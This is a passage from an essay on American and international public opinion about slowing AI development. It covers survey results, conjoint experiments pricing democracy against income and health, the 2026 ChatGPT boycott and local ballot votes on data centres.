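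The institute found the same pattern with data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. Support for a ban on new ones nearby was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, but 38% when the alternative included guardrails. The difference is smaller here, perhaps because people object to data centres for reasons that rules about AI can't address, such as noise and electricity prices. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a pair of surveys from the University of Pennsylvania, found that opposition to new data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months.

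These results make 63% a poor estimate of how many people would accept a long delay. Much of that support comes from people who want some rules and would accept a ban if it were the only option. The same is probably true of support for policies against dominance. A government that proposed halting AI development to stop one company from getting too far ahead could lose most voters to an opponent who proposed antitrust action or inspections instead.

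Respondents had to assume that the opponent's guardrails would prevent AI from escaping human control, which nobody can yet guarantee. If rules alone could not prevent dominance, voters would be choosing between a delay and a policy that didn't work, and the 66% who preferred guardrails might split quite differently.

### Safe doesn't necessarily mean slow

People who choose safety over speed may not expect that choice to delay AI's benefits. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the world, but only 55% called slowing AI down a good thing, according to The Straits Times. 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. So at least 18% of respondents put safe development first but did not endorse a slowdown.

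Anthropic found a similar gap in its 2025 survey of Americans. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% chose prioritising safety over growth as one of their top three answers, but only 27% chose slowing development. The most popular answer, at 47%, was making AI companies legally liable for harm. With only three choices, respondents who left out a slowdown did not necessarily oppose it. But many people think of safety as something companies owe them, which they can have without paying for it themselves or waiting longer for medical treatment.

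A majority still favours a slower pace when pollsters ask about pace alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% of Americans in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Most adults also considered it highly important for the government to use AI policy to grow the economy. They may see no conflict between slowing AI and growing the economy, and the pollsters did not suggest one when they asked about speed.

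Support for a slowdown also depends on the reason given. TIME mentions earlier AI Policy Institute polling in which 82% preferred slowing AI down because it might accidentally cause a catastrophe, while 8% wanted to speed it up. That is far more support than the 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, even though by September 2026 the news had become more alarming and AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. Support would probably be lower if preventing a monopoly were the only reason offered, since respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey felt less strongly about monopolies.

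### The benefits people expect from AI

How much people think they would be giving up depends on what they expect AI to bring. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults about AI's effects over the next ten years. They were most optimistic by far about medical research, where 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. In a second survey in June and July, 12% expected AI to be good for jobs and 58% expected it to be bad.

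Medicine was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected good than harm. Expectations about both medicine and the economy varied with age and use of AI:

| Group | Medicine: positive | Medicine: negative | Economy: positive | Economy: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 16% | 19% | 38% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 43% | 25% | 16% | 45% |
| Aged 65 and older | 63% | 9% | 21% | 29% |
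| Did not use AI in the past month | 31% | 27% | 8% | 44% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 72% | 10% | 28% | 34% |

Even the heaviest users of AI were more likely to expect economic harm than economic benefit. So a warning that restraint would slow AI-driven growth would hardly worry most Americans. Some may even welcome the slowdown, since they associate that growth with losing their jobs.

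People's hopes for AI follow the same pattern as their expectations. In Anthropic's survey, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's as one of their top three hopes from a list of 17. Helping people with disabilities was second at 36%, and technological progress in general and making life easier tied for third at 23% each. Anthropic would gain if people believed that AI will cure diseases, but Annenberg, which has no such interest, also found medicine far ahead.

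In Public First's 2024 poll, Americans most often recognised higher productivity and faster scientific progress as benefits of AI, but only 7% thought it was likely to raise workers' wages. Respondents apparently expected somebody else to get the money, which gives them another reason to dislike concentrated control. Workers would also lose little from a delay if most of the gains went to AI's owners.

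Jones's model predicts that people will give up growth more readily than health, because extra income matters less as people get richer. The surveys are consistent with that prediction but suggest a simpler reason. Many Americans don't expect to receive the extra income. This could change if AI visibly raised wages or governments shared its profits with the public, and support for restraint might then fall.

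The main polls therefore test whether people would give up the benefits they value least. "Innovation" and "capabilities" are abstract, and few people expect to benefit from growth. Most do expect faster medical research, but no forced choice in the main table mentions it specifically. Support for restraint would probably fall if it meant delaying a treatment for Alzheimer's, though these polls can't be used to estimate by how much.

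### Older and younger Americans

Whether older or younger people are more cautious depends largely on what they stand to lose. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred to develop AI slowly even if breakthroughs came later, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. Fox News found in May 2026 that 88% of voters aged 65 or over put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 supported required safety reviews, compared with 65% of all voters.

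The age pattern reversed when the alternative was staying ahead of China. Fox News found in December 2025 that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 or over to support a careful pace. Older people were also slightly more likely to choose the frontier in Public First's poll. Older Americans care much more about national leadership, which many younger people hardly value, so older people have more reason to oppose a slowdown that might help China.

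The evidence on age is mixed in polls that don't mention any loss. AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. It drew its respondents from opt-in online panels, whose younger members may be unusually comfortable with technology.

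Older people's preference for slower breakthroughs is surprising because they are the most optimistic about AI in medicine and have the least time to wait for it. Bostrom argued that old and sick people have the most reason to want superintelligence soon. Most older people in the Axios Harris poll evidently disagreed, at least when "breakthroughs" could mean anything. They might answer differently if the breakthrough were a treatment for a disease they already had.

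## Experiments that measure what people would trade for democracy and for AI rules

The forced-choice polls show that most Americans prefer safer AI to faster AI, but they don't measure how much speed people would give up before changing their minds. A conjoint experiment can estimate how much because it offers people many different trades instead of one. Researchers have used this method to study AI rules and, separately, to estimate how much extra income people would want in return for giving up free elections.

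### How choices become a price

Suppose researchers show people pairs of imaginary futures. In each future, either one company or several companies control the most capable AI, and a new cancer treatment arrives after one to five years. A computer picks both features at random. The researchers then calculate a price in three steps:

1. People choose 60% of the futures in which several companies control AI and 40% of those in which one does. Dispersed control therefore makes people 20 percentage points more likely to choose a future.
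2. Each extra year of waiting makes them 5 points less likely to choose it.
3. Dividing 20 by 5 gives four years. On average, people would wait up to four years longer for the treatment to have dispersed control.

Because the computer picks at random, the wait is the same on average under both kinds of control. A difference in popularity must therefore come from control itself. The general formula is

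price of a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of one unit of cost

The same calculation works if people rate each future instead of choosing between them.

The calculation assumes that the fifth year of waiting matters as much as the first, so its result is unreliable for waits much longer than those respondents were shown. It also divides by a measure of how strongly people react to a longer wait. If they barely react, that measure is close to zero, and a small error in it changes the result a lot. The result is also an average. An average of four years could come from a minority who would wait for decades and a majority who would hardly wait at all, in which case a referendum would reject a four-year wait.

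### Safety matters more than who writes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Everyone compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

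- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant.

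| Group or topic | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6* | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
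| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

A focus on safety mattered about twice as much as who wrote the rules and whether they were national or international, combined. National safety rules written by companies would win about 53% of their comparisons, while international innovation rules written by governments would win about 47%. People seem to care more about what AI rules are for than about who writes them. That is awkward for supporters of dispersed control, because a dominant company that convincingly promised safety might be quite popular.

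People's preference for governments over firms is also fragile. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third topics they saw than in the first, which implies they had almost no preference when they started.

China and the United States were the only countries where people did not favour international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The Chinese preference was strongest for warfare, even though international rules were most popular there overall. An agreement to stop either country from dominating AI would need both governments to sign, and neither would be under much public pressure to do so.

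Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had a degree, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. In the first group, the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller and the effect of government rules was 8.6 points larger. Most senior officials and executives belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

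None of these effects measures how much money or health people would give up, because a proposal that put safety first did not also mean a lower income or a longer wait for a cure. Respondents also liked most of the proposals, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that a safety purpose raised the average rating by only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

The experiment also did not vary whether one actor dominates AI. One company could still be far ahead of everyone else under government rules, and dozens of competitors could be subject to rules written by firms.

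### Jobs against privacy and fairness

An older experiment did put economic gains and losses on the table. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, asked 932 people in five countries which of two algorithms should be banned. The algorithms differed in their effects on jobs, in how they treated personal data, in whether they discriminated and in how easy they were to understand. The table shows how each feature changed the chance that people would ban an algorithm, in percentage points:

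| Feature | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

Dividing one effect by another shows roughly how people trade one thing for the other. New jobs fully offset the effect of taking data without consent in Britain, but only about 60% of it in Germany. These ratios are very uncertain because Ehret surveyed an average of fewer than 200 volunteers per country, in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

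The broader pattern is more reliable. People in all five countries disliked job losses and liked new jobs, but their reactions to ethical faults varied much more. Germans were more likely than average to ban an algorithm with every ethical fault, even if it created jobs and threatened none. So economic benefits don't automatically make people accept AI they object to for other reasons. Ehret did not vary who controls the AI, so the experiment can't show whether dominance is one of those reasons.

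### What people would want in return for free elections

The closest measurements of how people weigh wealth and health against self-government come from research that is not about AI. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. Respondents compared seven pairs of imaginary societies that differed in whether they had free elections, whether they had a public health system, the respondent's own income, the country's average income, the level of inequality, and whether people got ahead through effort or connections.

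The average American would want extra income equal to 219% of the national average, or about $13,000 a month, to accept a society without free elections. This estimate comes from Americans' ratings of societies on a scale from 0 to 10. Free elections raised the rating by 1.509 points, which is 2.19 times the 0.688 points added by extra personal income equal to the national average.

Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2024), in *The Value of Public Health*, used the same survey to price a public health system, so their results are not independent evidence. They do make it possible to express the value of elections in terms of healthcare:

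| Measure | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections, as extra income | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health system, as extra income | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Value of elections ÷ value of public health system | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

The survey asked about public health coverage, not health itself, so it doesn't show that Americans value democracy four times as much as health. About 30% of Americans preferred a society without a public health system, and right-leaning Americans placed little value on having one. Many of them presumably oppose government insurance but would still welcome a cure for cancer.

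The French results are stronger evidence that health benefits can compete with democracy. If two societies differed only in their elections, about three-quarters of respondents in each country would prefer the democratic one. Adserà and colleagues calculated that French support for the democracy would fall to slightly above half if only the undemocratic society had public healthcare. If the undemocratic society also rewarded effort over connections, a narrow majority of the French would give up free elections, while most Brazilians and Americans would still keep them.

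The income prices depend on a large extrapolation. Respondents saw personal incomes between 80% and 125% of the national average. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top raised an American's rating by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for free elections. The survey shows convincingly that none of these incomes came close to making up for the loss of elections. The figure of 219% is much less certain, because it assumes that extra income matters just as much far above the range respondents saw.

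### Prices in eight countries

A later experiment showed people a much wider range of incomes, from about a third of the national average to nearly three times as much. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, ran it in eight countries in spring 2025, surveying only city residents in China and India. They estimated a price for each respondent, and the table gives the median in each country:

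| Country | Extra income wanted in return for free elections |
|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% |
| United States | 119% |
| Mexico | 90% |
| South Africa | 80% |
| Philippines | 67% |
| India | 46% |
| Singapore | 41% |
| China | 27% |

Americans' price for democracy was 219% in the first survey and 119% in the second. Differences between the surveys probably explain much of the drop. The second survey added personal safety as a feature, used a different panel of respondents and calculated prices differently. It also showed larger gaps in income, which people may have found harder to ignore. Extra income equal to the national average made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a society in the first survey, and 20 to 30 points more likely in the second. The price of democracy evidently depends on what other features a survey includes, so the order of the countries is more reliable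 than the exact percentages.

The value people placed on elections varied far more between countries than the value they placed on income. In Ehret's experiment, reactions to ethical faults likewise varied more than reactions to jobs. American results are therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere would give up. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to favour free elections in a survey, though choosing between whole societies exposes a person's opinion less than answering a direct question does.

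In most countries, living in a society where people are rarely afraid to walk alone at night, rather than frequently afraid, was worth about 95% of average income. It was worth more in Singapore and the United States. People in China, India and Singapore valued this improvement in safety much more than free elections, so a dominant actor that kept the streets safe and incomes high might face little public opposition there.

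Adserà and colleagues also found that richer people would want more money to give up democracy. In most countries, respondents who saw below-average incomes for themselves would give up elections for an extra 20% to 50% of average income, while those who saw above-average incomes wanted 50% to 100%. Both groups cared about elections equally, but extra money was worth less to people who already had more. This supports Jones's assumption that extra consumption is worth less as people get richer. So if AI makes people rich, its owners would have to offer them more to give up their vote.

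### From free elections to dominance of AI

These prices can replace the earlier break-even example's guess that dominance would be as bad as losing 8 of 40 remaining years. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a year of life at today's average income is worth 6. Raising income to 2.19 times the average, which is what Americans in the 2025 survey wanted in exchange for losing free elections, adds 1 − 1/2.19 = 0.54 to that value, or 9%. Losing free elections would therefore be as bad as losing 9% of each remaining year, or 3.6 years out of 40.

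| Price of free elections | Equivalent loss of life | Chance of dominance must fall by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 219% (United States, 2021–22) | 4.6 years | 4.4 points |
| 119% (United States, 2025) | 3.6 years | 5.5 points |
| 27% (China, 2025) | 1.4 years | 14 points |

The last column again assumes that the delay shortens each person's life by 0.2 years. On these figures, a delay of eight or nine months would be worthwhile for the median American if it lowered the chance of dominance by about 5 percentage points. For the median respondent in urban China, the reduction would have to be nearly three times as large.

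The conversion is crude and probably understates the loss for people who care most about democracy. Jones's model caps the value of extra income, so the value of elections can never exceed 6.7 years out of 40 under this method. Someone who would not give up the vote for any sum would still count as losing 6.7 years.

The surveys also measured how much extra income people would want in return for giving up free elections, whereas preventing dominance would require them to make a sacrifice. Under the same assumptions, an American who wanted 119% more income to give up free elections would accept an income cut of about 35% to keep them. In practice, the two amounts could differ a great deal, because people often demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it.

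Losing free elections also differs from living under the dominance of one country or company. A dominant company might leave elections in place but make them matter less, and people may object less to that, since voters often overlook smaller breaches of democratic rules by politicians they support. People might object more if a foreign country dominated AI. Dominance could become permanent, and the surveys did not mention how long a society would go without elections.

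Another difficulty is that respondents chose between societies that definitely had free elections and ones that definitely did not, whereas a delay to AI would only change the chance of dominance. The break-even calculation treats a 5-point reduction in that chance as worth a twentieth of avoiding dominance altogether, but people don't reliably think about risk that way. They might ignore a fall from 20% to 15% and give up a lot for a fall from 5% to zero.

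The democracy experiments are still relevant to AI because they show that large numbers of people will weigh income and public services against a political institution, and that many would give up a lot for it. A government can't assume that voters will accept any political arrangement that makes them richer, or that people in Beijing and Buenos Aires will make the same sacrifice.

### Giving up health for a fairer distribution

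In the arguments about lives lost through delay, the outcome with more years of life is better. Many Americans don't judge health policy that way. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, asked people in 2023 to choose between two government programmes that cost the same. The first always gave seven extra years of healthy life to the best-off fifth of the population and three to the worst-off fifth. The second gave three extra years to the best-off fifth and between two and eight to the worst-off fifth, depending on the question.

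Among the 1,290 people with usable answers, 88% would give up some total health for a more equal distribution. The median respondent accepted four fewer years for the best-off (three instead of seven) to give the worst-off one more (four instead of three).

The researchers excluded another 774 people because their answers didn't fit any consistent pattern. Even if none of those people would have made the trade, 55% of everyone who completed the survey would still have supported it. Genentech, a drug company, paid for the research, and one of its employees helped design the survey. A British study using the same method found a similar result of 82%.

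However, most respondents were giving up other people's health. The programmes did nothing for the middle three-fifths of the population, where 757 of the 1,290 respondents placed themselves. Only 248 placed themselves in the better-off group, and they were less willing to trade. Delaying AI, by contrast, would make nearly everyone wait longer for treatment, including the person answering the survey.

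About a fifth of respondents chose the second programme every time, even when it gave the worst-off fifth less than the first. Some may value equality that highly, but others had probably stopped reading the numbers. Slejko and colleagues therefore give reasonable evidence that people care about more than total health, but weaker evidence about how much of their own health they would sacrifice. Wanting health to be distributed fairly is also different from wanting power to be distributed fairly.

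### An experiment on dominance itself

A direct test would put dominance, health and income into the same choice. Each respondent would compare pairs of AI policies, and a computer would vary four features at random:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who might come to dominate AI | An American company, the US government, the Chinese government, a group of democracies |
| Chance that this happens | 2%, 10%, 20%, 40% |
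| Delay to an effective treatment for Alzheimer's disease | None, 1 year, 3 years, 10 years |
| Loss of household income each year | None, 2%, 5%, 15% |

Respondents would first read a neutral definition of dominance, because a word like "monopolise" would invite them to object to the word itself. In the experiments on LessWrong, nearly everyone rejected sole control when they lost nothing by rejecting it, so the sacrifices here have to be specific and large enough for many people to refuse them. The income differences in the 2021–22 democracy survey were so small that the researchers had to guess how much income people would give up for democracy.

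The researchers would then calculate how long a delay people would accept to reduce the danger from each actor. In an invented example, cutting the chance of dominance by 10 percentage points makes people 8 points more likely to choose a policy when the actor is an American company, 12 points when it is the Chinese government and 4 points when it is the US government. If each year of delay makes them 4 points less likely to choose the policy, they would accept two years of delay for the same 10-point cut when the actor is the company, three years when it is the Chinese government and one year when it is their own government.

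Measuring the trade-off separately for each of four actors requires a large sample. With 2,012 Americans, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate the effect of each feature to within about 1.5 points. Dividing that sample among four actors would double the margin of error, so matching their precision would take about 8,000 people in each country. Researchers should include at least China, India and the United States, because the value people place on elections differs so much between them.

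Many people struggle with percentages, so respondents should see each risk as a number of dots out of 100 and answer a practice question. Researchers should keep respondents who get the question wrong in the main results, because those people can vote too. Researchers should also ask whether respondents believed that the delay would lower the risk, because someone who rejects a three-year delay may care a great deal about preventing dominance but doubt that the policy would work.

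Finally, the survey should record each person's age and whether they or a close relative has dementia, since the average answer could hide disagreement between healthy and sick people.

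## What people do when the cost is real

People's behavior is a useful check on the polls, and at first sight it contradicts them. Majorities of Americans want AI restrained and distrust the companies that make it, yet the public has adopted those companies' products very quickly. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT passed that mark by June 2026.

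### Using AI while distrusting its makers

About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Most of this use goes to a few companies. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in June a large panel of internet users sent 50% of their prompts to ChatGPT, 30% to Google's Gemini and 11% to Claude. Yet most Americans think big technology companies have too much power, and in May large majorities told CBS News (2026) that AI companies encourage people to use AI to increase the companies' own power.

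Someone might value a chatbot at $200 a year but be willing to pay $1,000 a year to prevent one company from dominating AI. If they alone quit, they lose the $200 benefit and the company still has a billion users. If a law took the chatbot away from everyone and did prevent dominance, they would be $800 a year better off. They can therefore keep using the chatbot and vote for the law without contradiction.

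Quitting also puts little financial pressure on the companies. In August, 4.5% of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026), so roughly nine in ten users had no subscription to cancel.

People can also find AI useful and still think it harms society. In an October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Some people use AI without choosing to. Google put an AI summary on 39% of desktop searches in June, according to Digiday, and people who dislike AI see those summaries too.

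King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a June survey of 2,055 British adults, in which 42% said they deliberately limited how much they used AI. Their most common reasons were privacy and security (29%) and preferring to keep working as they already did (22%), neither of which concerns who controls AI. Someone who keeps medical records out of a chatbot protects their own privacy, so this is not evidence that people would make a sacrifice to keep power dispersed.

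Generation Z was more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it, so regular use is evidently a poor sign of approval. In the same survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

### The ChatGPT boycott

The largest consumer protest against an AI company in 2026 began at the end of February, when OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users leaving in protest. More than 1.5 million people joined a campaign called QuitGPT, according to *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (OECD, 2026).

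The number of people who joined a campaign doesn't tell us how many stopped using the product. Estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, are more informative. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these figures for the United States:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | +295% on the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, 28 February | −13% on the day before |
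| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | −5% on the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | −2% on the week before |
| ChatGPT website visits, 1 March | −17% on the week before |

The jump in uninstalls was from a low base, since few people normally delete the app on any given day. Daily users fell by much less, and part of the Saturday drop may have been due to the weekend. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users a few months later. Even if all 1.5 million campaigners had left for good, they would have been about 0.15% of that total.

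The protesters also gave up very little. They objected mainly to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and they could keep using AI by switching to Claude, which overtook ChatGPT in US downloads on 2 March. Claude had recently made switching easier by adding a feature for importing a user's history from other chatbots. The boycott is decent evidence that some people will change companies over a political objection, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether they would go without AI.

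Switching also did little to disperse control. ChatGPT's share of prompts in the panel fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, but the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rose from 89% to 91%. Gemini gained most, probably because Google builds it into products people already have.

### Votes on data centres

Americans came closer to making a real sacrifice in the elections of 3 November 2026. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was the small town of Harwood, North Dakota. Some majorities were large. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 79% of voters in Sunbury supported a ban on large facilities and 87% in Perry approved restrictions.

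These voters were turning down money. WVXU cites a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that put data centre investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030, in addition to jobs and tax revenue. Voters seem to have known about some of these benefits. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) mentions earlier polling in which more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it.

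The restrictions were often mild, however. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato, a free-market think tank, opposes a national ban on data centres, but it is right that not all 40 successful measures were bans. Elsewhere, measures commonly capped a facility's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, and one type lasted only 180 days. Projects that already have permits will largely go ahead.

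Few voters seem to have been thinking about who controls AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, which could include fear of concentrated power. One Ohio organiser told WVXU that the results proved "we can beat big tech", but he had started campaigning after developers proposed two projects near his home.

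A town that bans data centres gives up local tax revenue and avoids the noise, but its residents don't have to wait longer for AI's benefits. Their chatbots run just as well on computers in another state, and if AI research produces a new cancer drug, they will get it as soon as everyone else.

Such votes could even help the companies that are already ahead. According to National Law Review, existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, so making it harder to build more could protect their position.

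### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

A politician deciding whether to slow AI needs to know how many people will vote on the issue, as well as how many agree. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters in the autumn which of 16 issues were very important to their vote. AI came 11th:

| Issue | Democratic supporters | Republican supporters | All voters |
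|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 88% | 82% | 84% |
| Future of democracy | 85% | 69% | 73% |
| Healthcare | 82% | 53% | 68% |
| Immigration | 53% | 72% | 59% |
| AI | 54% | 34% | 44% |

Data centres mattered more than this ranking suggests. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But voters could name many major factors. In the CBS News exit poll (2026), about nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said so of government corruption. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

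Democrats who had campaigned partly on pausing data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. It is hard to say how much that position helped them, because Democrats generally had a very good year, with an unpopular president and widespread anger about prices.

Dominance of AI could become a much bigger electoral issue if voters came to see it as a threat to democracy, but so far there is little sign that they do. In the CBS News poll, people who put democracy first were especially likely to call government corruption crucial to their vote, which suggests they were thinking of more familiar abuses.

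### When democratic principles compete with party loyalty

Voters who care about democracy may not defend it if doing so helps the other party. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested this with 1,691 American voters in 2018. Each voter saw 16 pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature and chose one from each pair. The candidates' parties, policies and personal details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should prosecute journalists or ignore rulings by judges from the other party.

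An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%, but most people stayed loyal to their party. When a Democrat faced a Republican, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate if neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position, and 54.8% did if their own candidate had, so only about 13% of the candidate's supporters switched.

Graham and Svolik then looked only at contests that resembled real ones, with a Democrat and a Republican who disagreed on policy in the usual directions. The penalty fell to 3.5 points, and the margin of error included zero. They calculated that a penalty of this size would change the result only in races decided by less than about 7 points. Only 5% of races for the House of Representatives were that close in 2016, and 15% in 2018.

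These candidates were still imaginary, but a real election produced a similar result. The night before Montana's special election for the House in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared how the postal vote and the election-day vote had each changed since 2016, using 87 precincts that counted them separately. They estimate that the assault reduced Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by 3.6 points, though he still won the election by 6 points. The losses were largest in politically moderate precincts.

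Postal ballots made up 73% of the total. If those voters had known about the assault and reacted the same way, Gianforte's share of the two-party vote would have fallen from about 53% to just under 51%, and he would still have won. One assault is not a clear attack on democracy, though, and some voters may not have heard about it in time.

These small penalties seem to conflict with the conjoint experiments in which Americans wanted large sums to give up free elections. The results probably differ because those experiments removed elections altogether, while Graham and Svolik deliberately chose smaller violations that real politicians have attempted. A country or company might also come to dominate AI in small steps, such as an exclusive government contract or an exemption from a safety rule. Voters could overlook each step if their own party supported it, even if most would reject the final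 result.

### Asteroids and public spending

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025), who commented on Jones's estimate of how much to spend on AI risk, looks at what governments have spent to guard against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of Americans gave top priority to NASA's asteroid defence and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find most of the larger nearby asteroids by 2020, but at first provided hardly any money. From 2015 to 2024 the United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence, or about $6 per person over the decade.

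Chevalier works out what this implies about the value of a life:

1. The annual risk of an asteroid devastating the United States is about 2.4 in a million.
2. NASA's work has perhaps halved that risk, which removes about 12 in a million over ten years.
3. For 340 million people, this is equivalent to preventing about 4,100 deaths.
4. At a generous cost of $3 billion, the country paid around $0.75 million per death prevented, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as the benchmark.

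The calculation is rough. More than a third of the risk in the first step comes from asteroids that would destroy a city, yet Chevalier counts them as if they would kill everyone in the country. Leaving them out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

But a low price doesn't prove that people value the result little. Someone who buys a loaf for $2 might have been willing to pay $10. If NASA found a cheap way to deflect asteroids and further spending would have achieved little, Congress could have valued each life at $10 million and still spent only $3 billion. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that every extra dollar is equally effective, which seems unlikely for a programme whose main achievement was a single successful test.

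The comparison is more useful as evidence about politics. Nearly everyone approved of asteroid defence, but few people made it a condition of their vote, and Congress could safely ignore its own target for years. Support for preventing AI dominance could easily be just as broad and have just as little effect. Governments would also be tempted to leave the restraint to others, since a country that restrains its own companies bears the loss while other countries share the protection. Asteroid defence, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to give up a profitable industry.

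### How far to discount the polls

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, a gap researchers call hypothetical bias. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 50 papers containing 159 comparisons and finds that stated amounts were 3.2 times the real ones on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that people overstate by a factor of two. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* finds a gap of only 21%.

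The next table applies each estimate to the 35% income cut that an American might accept to keep free elections, according to the earlier calculation, and to an invented survey answer of three years' delay:

| Source of the discount | A 35% income cut becomes | A three-year delay becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 29% | 2.5 years |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 18% | 1.5 years |
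| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 11% | 11 months |

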